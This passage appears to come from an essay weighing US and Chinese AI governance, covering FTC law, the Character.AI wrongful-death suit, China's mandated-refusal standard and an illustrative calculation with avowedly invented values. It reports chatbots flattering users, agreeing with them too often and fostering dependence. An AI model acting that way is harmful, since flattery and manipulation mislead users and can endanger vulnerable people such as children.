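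The main federal law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. It covers hidden advertisements and false promises about privacy, but it may not cover a model that merely agrees with its user too often. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children.

Product liability law may reach further. After a 14-year-old Florida boy killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could rule on it. If courts eventually treat chatbot output as protected speech, American governments will struggle to ban flattery, though they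 could probably still require warnings and protect children.

The same legal tradition stops American officials from censoring AI as China does. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard calls for developers to list questions that their models should refuse and ensure that the models refuse at least 95% of them. A Chinese user can therefore get help with a marriage or a business plan, but not an open discussion of whether the Party should rule. These restrictions directly impede reflection on the subject where a one-party state most needs correction.

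The measured effects of American products are small by comparison, although the trials lasted only weeks and tested weaker models than people use now. Chinese users face much of the same flattery and dependence, as well as censorship. Market incentives therefore lower the value of both US-led and China-led outcomes, probably somewhat more for a US-led one because it depends more on free reflection. If they reduced the earlier invented values from 0.8 to 0.7 for a US-led outcome and from 0.3 to 0.25 for a China-led one, the gap would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, and the tolerable added risk from racing would rise only from 13.3% to 13.7%.
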